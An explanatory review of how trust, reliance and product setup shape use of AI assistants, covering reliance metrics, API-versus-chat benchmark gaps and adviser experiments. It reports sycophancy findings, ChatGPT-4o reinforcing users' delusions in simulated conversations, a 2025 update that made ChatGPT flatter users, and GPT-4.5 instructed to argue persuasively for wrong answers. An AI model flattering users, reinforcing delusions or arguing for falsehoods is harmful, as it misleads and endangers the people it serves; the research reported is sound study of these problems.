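# How context, trust and workflow shape the use of AI assistants and reliance on them

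## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions or carry out tasks on request, such as chatbots, coding tools and diagnostic aids in a clinic. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. Users always reach the model through a surrounding system of hidden instructions, search, memory, tools, permissions and interface, and the same model can work well for people in one such system and badly in another. The outcome also depends on what people believe about the assistant and what they do with its output. Researchers studied these beliefs and behaviors for decades with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers before they turned to AI, and their terms distinguish several things that everyday language treats as one.

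*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu for Microsoft, gives the example of a user who asks a language model for an accomplished Canadian singer and gets "Johnny Cash", who was American. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, want the name for a pub quiz. Anna uses the assistant every day and trusts it, but she knows where Cash came from, so she doesn't rely on the answer and strikes it out. Ben doesn't trust the assistant because he considers chatbots unreliable, but the quiz starts in ten minutes, so he relies on the answer and copies it onto his sheet.

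Trust is a person's attitude that a tool will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the tool's output, acting on it or letting the tool act. The definition of trust comes almost unchanged from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which adds that the person must have something to lose. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also produce reliance without much trust, as Ben's deadline did. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but follows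 the advice after concluding that it is still the best option.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. A questionnaire therefore gives some information about behaviour, but researchers who want to know what people do with an assistant still need to observe them using it.

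Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or delegating work the tool does badly. Ben's quiz sheet is an example. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using output that is right, as Ben would have done if the reply had been "Joni Mitchell", who is Canadian, and he had discarded it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, case by case. Calibrated trust is the corresponding attitude, in which trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool is at the task.

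### Ideas from research on automation

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is choosing to turn the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

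Their account of disuse suggests that rejecting automation can be reasonable. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who had not considered how rare the fault was. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy checks. Over 100,000 checks, the alarm sounds 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is none, so an operator who ignores every alarm is wrong about one time in eleven.

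Misuse has produced the better-known accidents. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This kind of lax monitoring is usually called complacency. Operators assume that a system is working and stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The terms overlap, and the ship's crew could illustrate either, but complacency concerns attention over time while automation bias concerns a particular decision. Parasuraman and Riley made much the same distinction when they listed monitoring failures and decision biases as separate results of misuse.

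Trusting people may be better than others at noticing when automation fails. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further work, that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

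Automation researchers therefore also ask where a person's trust comes from. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as workload or risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or from its reputation. Anna's trust in her assistant is mostly learned, and a failure or two could change it. A first-time user's trust rests mainly on temperament, circumstances and what they have heard about the system.

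Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Trust can match capability on average and still be wrong for each task. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of translations right but only 55% of legal citations, and a user who asks for both equally often expects 75% on each. The user's overall expectation is correct, but they will waste time checking sound translations and let false citations through. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one function of a system, or to its condition at one moment, instead of to the whole system over the long run.

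Specificity is probably the harder of the two with a chatbot, which handles translation, law and cooking in the same window and the same tone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that this versatility can create the illusion that a chatbot is competent at everything.

### Two ratios

To measure reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done alone. Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advice, the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers, sees the advice and then answers again. For each of 16 hotel reviews, their 200 participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw a text classifier's answer and could then revise their own. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the experimenters chose reviews so that it was right on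 exactly half of them, which gave participants many chances to reject wrong advice.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so each review ends in one of eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which participant and classifier agreed from the start, because when advice merely confirms an opinion nobody can tell whose judgement the participant followed. From the other four they built two ratios:

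- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A low score on relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

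Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means they kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right and the advice was wrong, and 70% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was right. They therefore seem to have mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

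Another group saw the same verdicts with the most influential words of the review highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, about the same as without the highlighting. So this group did distinguish good advice from bad, but only slightly. The highlighting seems to have changed what people did but not their average trust in the classifier, which was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

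A design can also raise one ratio while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that pointed to features of a case with explanations that showed examples. The example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than the feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all (the confidence interval for the reduction was 1 to 25%). Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made the example-based explanations look like a success.

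### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, a person working alone answers 60 correctly, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 48 questions (80% of 60), only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. Suppose also that the person has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 25%.

| Before the advice | Questions | Right in the end | What happens |
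|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | The person keeps the shared answer |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | The person switches in 75% of them |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | The person holds firm in 25% of them |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | With two options, both gave the same wrong answer |
| Total | 100 | 75 | |

The pair gets 75 right, more than the person's 60 but fewer than the AI's 80. With perfect reliance, it would get 48 + 32 + 12 = 92 right. The pair could therefore have achieved complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, but it did not. Pairs in many real experiments also fail to achieve it.

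The person in this example follows the AI at a reasonable rate but does so indiscriminately, switching to its answer in 24 of the 32 disagreements where the AI is right and in 9 of the 12 where it is wrong, which is 75% in both cases. Switching at random 75% of the time would work as well on average. Anyone who follows the AI at a fixed rate, regardless of whether it is right, can expect between 60 and 80 right answers. At a relative AI reliance of 75%, the person would have to keep their own answer in more than 8 of the 12 cases where the AI is wrong for the pair to outperform the AI alone.

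### What agreement rates leave out

Many experimenters report simpler measures than the two ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found each measure in eight of them. Both are easy to compute, but neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

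In the worked example, the final answer matches the AI's on 89 questions: the 48 that both had right, the 24 good switches, the 9 bad ones, and the 8 that both had wrong. People can reach the same 89% agreement rate with very different accuracy, so the rate alone doesn't show over-reliance. Someone who switched in all 32 cases where only the AI was right, and in just 1 of the 12 where only the AI was wrong, would finish with 91 right answers. Someone who switched in 21 of the 32 and all of the 12 would finish with 69.

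Part of the problem is that each person and the AI already agreed on 56 questions by coincidence, before any advice appeared. Counting switches only among the 44 disagreements excludes those agreements, but all three people still score the same, 33 out of 44.

Clinical data also show a difference between agreeing with an AI and being influenced by it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four diagnostic studies in *Under what influence*, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between studies. With MRI scans, clinicians anchored on their own first judgement strongly enough to undercut any benefit the AI might have had.

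Splitting agreement by whether the AI was right is an improvement, and Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that did this, as many as used the two ratios. But it still mixes two kinds of error. The person in the worked example accepts 17 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 85%, but had made the same mistake unaided on 8 of those 17 questions. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis on an AI's advice and one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

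A single combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead because, when an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In the worked example, always following the AI would lift the pair from 75 to 80. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in plain language raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

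Most of these measurements were made under a narrow range of conditions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, often on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, and seven used a simulated AI.

### A benchmark from decision theory

Hindsight also makes over-reliance hard to judge. Passi and colleagues quote a case from Fok and Weld in which a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This counts as over-reliance if judged by the outcome, but following the AI was a plainly sensible strategy given the two track records, and most people would probably agree.

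Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, express the strategic view mathematically. They start from a contradiction in the usual definitions. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person has apparently relied on it too little, since always accepting its advice would have scored higher. Yet when researchers sort the errors, most are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance. In the worked example, too, 17 of the pair's 25 errors are wrong AI answers accepted and 8 are right ones rejected.

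Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who must choose between the same two answers. The baseline is the score this decision-maker gets without looking at individual cases, when it can only pick the party that does better overall and always use that party's answer. The benchmark is its score when it looks at each case and draws every justified inference from it. The difference between the two scores is the most that collaboration could add. The appropriate reliance level is the rational decision-maker's γ.

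One further score lets them split a person's losses. They calculate what a rational chooser would achieve if forced to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between the benchmark and this constrained score is reliance loss, the price of following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, the price of following it on the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance between baseline and benchmark, so that experiments with different payoffs become comparable.)

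For the 100 questions, the method gives opposite diagnoses depending on what the person could have known. In the first case, every question contains enough clues to show who is right. The benchmark is then 92, and the rational chooser sides with the AI in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or 73%. The real person sides with it in 33, or 75%, which is almost ideal. A rational chooser who had to side with the AI 33 times would accept its 32 right answers and one wrong one, for a score of 91. Reliance loss is therefore 1 question and discrimination loss is 16, so the remedy would be to help the person spot the AI's errors.

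Suppose instead that the questions contain no such clues. The rational chooser sides with the AI every time and scores 80, the same as the baseline. Someone held to a 75% acceptance rate can expect at most 75, which is what the real person got. All 5 lost questions are reliance loss. The person under-relies, and telling them how accurate the AI is might be enough to correct this. Their behaviour is the same in both versions. Schemmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow whichever party is better on average, and that judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern a person can learn.

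Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given online participants multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, and had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did accept the AI's answer more often than the rational chooser would have, but this excess reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, which suggests using explanations to highlight the AI's likely failures rather than trying to lower trust across the board. In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, and there was hardly any complementarity to find.

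The method's weak point is its benchmark. When every case is a different piece of text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases just like a given one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that assumes the rational chooser could have known each outcome. This can overestimate how well the rational chooser would do, and so tends to make human discrimination look worse. They repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate that groups similar cases, and their conclusions held.

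### Long texts and chains of actions

All of these measures assume a single answer that is right or wrong, and most also require the person's own answer beforehand. For numerical estimates, researchers can still use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. These measures suit a draft contract or a block of code much less well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may adopt one sentence and reject the next, or accept an argument while ignoring the recommendation it supports, and that over a long conversation the user's ideas and the model's become hard to tell apart. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases from a language model. An agreement rate for the whole brief would be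 of little use there, because the harm came from those six citations.

They propose recording how much of the output users adopt and whether they open the sources, and judging reliance by results. By this measure, someone who uses the model and does not reach the goal has over-relied on it. This suits open-ended work, where there may be no correct text to compare the output with. It also brings back the problem of hindsight, because a user who relied on the model sensibly but had bad luck counts as over-reliant.

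An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Reliance on an agent begins when the user decides to delegate a task to it. The agent may then show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Small error rates accumulate over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 82%. Users seldom work out what a step should be before approving it, so there is usually no first answer from which to calculate either ratio. An experimenter can still plant harmful actions among harmless ones and count how many of each the user approves.

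## Why does the same model behave differently in different products?

In the previous section's worked example, the AI had a fixed accuracy of 80%. A real assistant's accuracy is not fixed, because it depends partly on the surrounding system. The right level of trust for one product can therefore be too high or too low for another that uses the same model.

### From the chat window to the model and back

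A chat app may alter a user's message before the model receives it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that one chat site turned long pasted text into a file attachment. If Anna, the quiz player, pasted a long tenancy agreement into that site and asked how much notice she must give her landlord, the model could receive the agreement as an attachment instead of as text in her message.

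The company's servers then select a model to answer. The choice may depend on Anna's subscription, a trial the company is running on some accounts, or the subject of the conversation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this switching also happens through the API, which developers and testers use to send requests directly to a model.

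Next, the app adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message and that the user usually doesn't see. If the company uses it to ask for short answers, Anna may get a single number without the exceptions. If the company asks for caution on legal questions, she may get advice to see a lawyer and no number at all. An API request has no system prompt by default, but a developer can add one.

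The app may also add earlier turns of the conversation and facts saved from past conversations. A saved note that Anna lives in Edinburgh would steer the answer towards Scottish law, which helps her only if she still lives there. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which memory, retrieved documents and long conversations made models perform worse or less consistently.

If the app offers web search or access to Anna's files, the model can request a search. The app runs it and gives the model the results as text. A current government page can correct outdated information from the model's training data, but a page about another country can introduce an error into an answer that would otherwise have been right. Calculators and other tools work similarly, and the product's permissions determine which ones the model can use.

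The company chooses the settings under which the model writes its answer. A reasoning setting limits how much working the model produces before it answers. Sampling settings such as temperature control how random the choice of each word is, which is one reason Anna may get a different answer if she asks again. A filter may then block or replace the answer, and the app displays the result as headings, links and formatted text. The formatting doesn't change the wording, but it may affect how much Anna believes the answer.

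### The same questions through the API and the chat site

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is a cheap and easy way to send thousands of questions. To find out whether the results also hold for chat products, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat product between March and May 2026. They asked each system every question five times by each route. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Six covered general abilities such as school science, arithmetic and common sense. The other three covered social bias, specialist factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

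Much of the work went into ruling out other causes of a difference. Within each provider, all the accounts had the same subscription and settings, and every request came from the same network. The researchers switched off memory and other personal settings, disabled web search and other tools, and opened a new chat for each question. The exception was Gemini's search, which could not be disabled, so they began each Gemini question, on both routes, with a request not to use it. Because companies update models without notice, the software held each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. The researchers stripped the formatting from the chat answers and marked both sets of answers with the same automatic procedure. They checked 1,280 of the marks by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them.

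Answers through the API were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average. A simple comparison of all the answers would overstate the certainty of this figure, because five attempts at one question are not five independent pieces of evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of interest from differences between groups in the data:

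correct = β₀ + β₁x + γ₀ⱼ + γ₁ⱼx + uₖ + vₗ + error

Here x is 1 for an answer through the API and 0 for an answer through the chat site, so β₁ is the average gap between the two. The term γ₀ⱼ allows benchmark j to be easier or harder than the rest, and γ₁ⱼ allows the gap to differ between benchmarks. The terms uₖ and vₗ account for each system's ability and each question's difficulty. The estimate of β₁ was 3.40 points (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 5.58). A second method, which resampled the questions but kept the nine benchmarks fixed, produced a similar gap of 3.19 points with a much narrower interval (2.81 to 3.58). Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to be about how well the result would generalize to other benchmarks.

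All seven systems did better overall through the API than through the chat site, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The gap varied a great deal between benchmarks and was close to zero on school science. The API was ahead in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the chat site was ahead in seven.

The gap between API and chat results was largest on sycophancy, at about 12 points, and averaged only about 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks. The sycophancy test uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has two versions, one in which the forum's readers sided with the writer and one rewritten so that the writer is at fault. A system fails if it says the writer did nothing wrong in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% through the chat site, so the API result alone would have greatly understated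 the chat site's sycophancy on this test.

The chat answers were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat site. The worst case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test in which the system picks one of two options to fill a blank in a sentence. The model's consistency fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% through the chat site, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 75%.

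Wang and colleagues compare the gap between API and chat to the loss from downgrading a model by a full version, but their data give this comparison little support. Through the API, the average absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant was 4.5 points, about the size of GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between API and chat. But the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so downgrading would have raised most of the scores.

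### Changing the instructions and settings

Testers could keep using the cheaper API if they could make it recreate a chat product. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding system prompts to their API questions. The companies' real prompts are hidden, so the researchers used publicly circulated versions for five of the systems. These versions may have been incomplete or out of date. The table shows three of the larger effects on accuracy. A higher score on the sycophancy test means less sycophancy.

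| System and benchmark | API alone | API with system prompt | Chat site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant, choosing how a scene continues | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The first two columns in each row come from the same API model but differ by 9 to 30 points. Instructions alone can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal, in either direction. But the prompts did not make the API a good stand-in for the chat site. They moved the scores for GPT 5.3 and Claude further from the chat result, and overshot it for Gemini. Over all 45 combinations tested, the average size of the gap between the API and the chat site fell by only 0.1 points, which is well within chance. The prompts did reproduce most of the chat sites' inconsistency, lowering agreement between repeated API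 answers from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat sites' 94.8%.

Other settings made less difference. The researchers varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two benchmarks, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. Varying the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, with a range of 2.2 points.

The study's main limitation is that Wang and colleagues could match the API and chat models only approximately. Companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers a chat message, so the researchers paired each chat product with the API model that seemed closest from its name and documentation. If a chat site was running a different version, some of the gap came from the model and not from the layers around it. Either way, the published score overstates what users of the chat site get, but anyone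 who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause.

The 3.4 points also come from a stripped-down chat site without memory, search or long conversations, which are probably the features that vary most between users. Search might well have improved the factual answers, and a long, friendly conversation might have made the sycophancy worse.

### Conversations with delusional users

Kirgis and colleagues tested longer conversations to find out how ChatGPT responds to someone who is slipping into delusion, and whether tests through the API reflect that accurately. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting, easily led user. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages and ran for 20 turns. In one opening message, the user has slept for two hours and reports that the lifts in the building keep stopping at the floor they were thinking of. Others concern vaccine secrecy or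 control of the weather.

The researchers ran all 14 with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat site, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into the chat site by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating each instance of a harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) or a protective one (such as suggesting professional help) from 1 to 3 for strength. The scores below are average totals per reply.

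| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the chat site, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the API version instead looked slightly safer. This reversal is less certain than the ChatGPT-4o result, because the difference of 0.31 in ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviours is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Still, a tester could not correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. API results also overstated the progress between models. Harmful behaviour fell to less than a sixth of its earlier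 level through the API, but only to about a third on the chat site.

ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes to different degrees through the API and on the chat site. The gap was widest at the start of a conversation and had closed after about turn 15, possibly because the instructions at the beginning of a chat lose influence as the conversation grows. The audit can't rule out other explanations, but it suggests a short test of the chat site would have made ChatGPT-4o look safer than it was. One assistant noted that the model calmed the user and recommended professional help for five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh.

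The audit is small, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall harmful and protective scores, but the main results held with either grader's scores.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can change while its name stays the same. They based their test on SpiralBench and compared their API results from October 2025 with SpiralBench's August results from the same opening messages. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but by October the proportions had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change.

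Users sometimes notice when an assistant's behavior changes. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Companies can also rewrite a live product's system prompt without announcing it, and a user could not easily tell from the chat window whether the prompt or the model had changed.

### When the setup raises the score

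The software around a model can also improve its results, sometimes by much more than the gaps that Wang and colleagues measured. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

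ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives a more detailed breakdown for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation grows long. The best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one.

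The setup also changed how much reasoning effort affected the score. The score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard setup, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the adapted one. Someone who tested only one setup would have misjudged the effect of reasoning effort in the other, and a company choosing a reasoning level for its product could easily make the same mistake. At maximum effort, the adapted run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard run, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again after every move.

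OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed over which setup is fair. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. Both arguments seem right. The standard setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapted one shows what a model can do in software designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes results from both.

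### What a test score tells a buyer

A score is good evidence that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but much weaker evidence of what a particular product will do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI relied on a 99.9% score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, although the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without describing either setup, so a buyer could attribute the whole difference to progress in the model. With the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, and the remaining 37 points came from changing the setup.

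Models are more likely to keep their relative order in a product when their scores are far apart than when they are close. Wang and colleagues compared API and chat rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the test of specialist knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On a broad test of academic subjects, where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%, it was 0.11, so the API ranking was almost no help in predicting the chat ranking. Even a gap of several points can reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on WinoGrande by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but scored slightly lower on the chat site, at 88.3% against 89.0%.

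How a buyer should interpret a score therefore depends on what they are buying. An API score is a reasonable starting point for a company building its own product through the API, but the company's system prompt could change the result as much as the prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment did. For an organisation paying for chat subscriptions, the API score may describe a configuration that its staff will never use. Either buyer would want to know when the test was run, which exact model was used, how it was accessed, and what instructions and tools it had. They could then put a sample of their own questions to the actual product, asking each several times because the answers vary, and repeat the test after updates. Even this would measure only the assistant's answers, and people who work with an assistant often get worse results than it gets alone.

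## Do people rely on an assistant more when it is right than when it is wrong?

In recent experiments, people usually followed an assistant's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but the difference was mostly between 6 and 13 percentage points, and they still followed most of the wrong answers. How well they told right answers from wrong ones depended largely on what they already knew about the question and whether they learned afterwards who had been right. Someone who does worse than the assistant they work with must be rejecting its right answers more often than they catch its wrong ones.

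### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, psychologists disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, and then asked whether they would rather bet money on the model or on a human forecaster. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human, a tendency the researchers called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated a number, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

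The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and his colleagues measured trust after people had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg and her colleagues mostly measured it before people had seen how the algorithm performed. People may well start out trusting an algorithm and then lose that trust once they see it make mistakes.

Some mistakes probably reduce people's trust more than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. This could matter for language models, which sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones.

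The advice in both of the older experiments was a number. A chatbot can also explain its answer and respond to objections, which might help people spot a bad answer or might persuade them to accept it.

### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size. The questions were hard enough that participants got about half of them right, as they would by guessing.

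Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some participants, always wrong for others and, in some experiments, right half the time for a third group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

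| Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random.

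People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser with a bad record, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to reliance. The 10-point gap in the last row, which seems to favour the adviser that was always wrong, could easily be due to chance.

"Always right" describes only the first four conversations. In the last two rows, the participant had the right answer, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Everyone who switched, including the 67%, was therefore over-relying. By Schemmer and colleagues' measure, relative self-reliance was 79% when feedback had exposed a bad record, but only 33% when it had confirmed a good one.

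In the rows about unsure participants, some people may have switched without being persuaded, because they were nearly guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. That comes to about 40% for the questions people were unsure of and about 3% for those they were confident about. The 61% in the first row is therefore about 21 points above chance, and the 48% in the last row is about 45 points above it.

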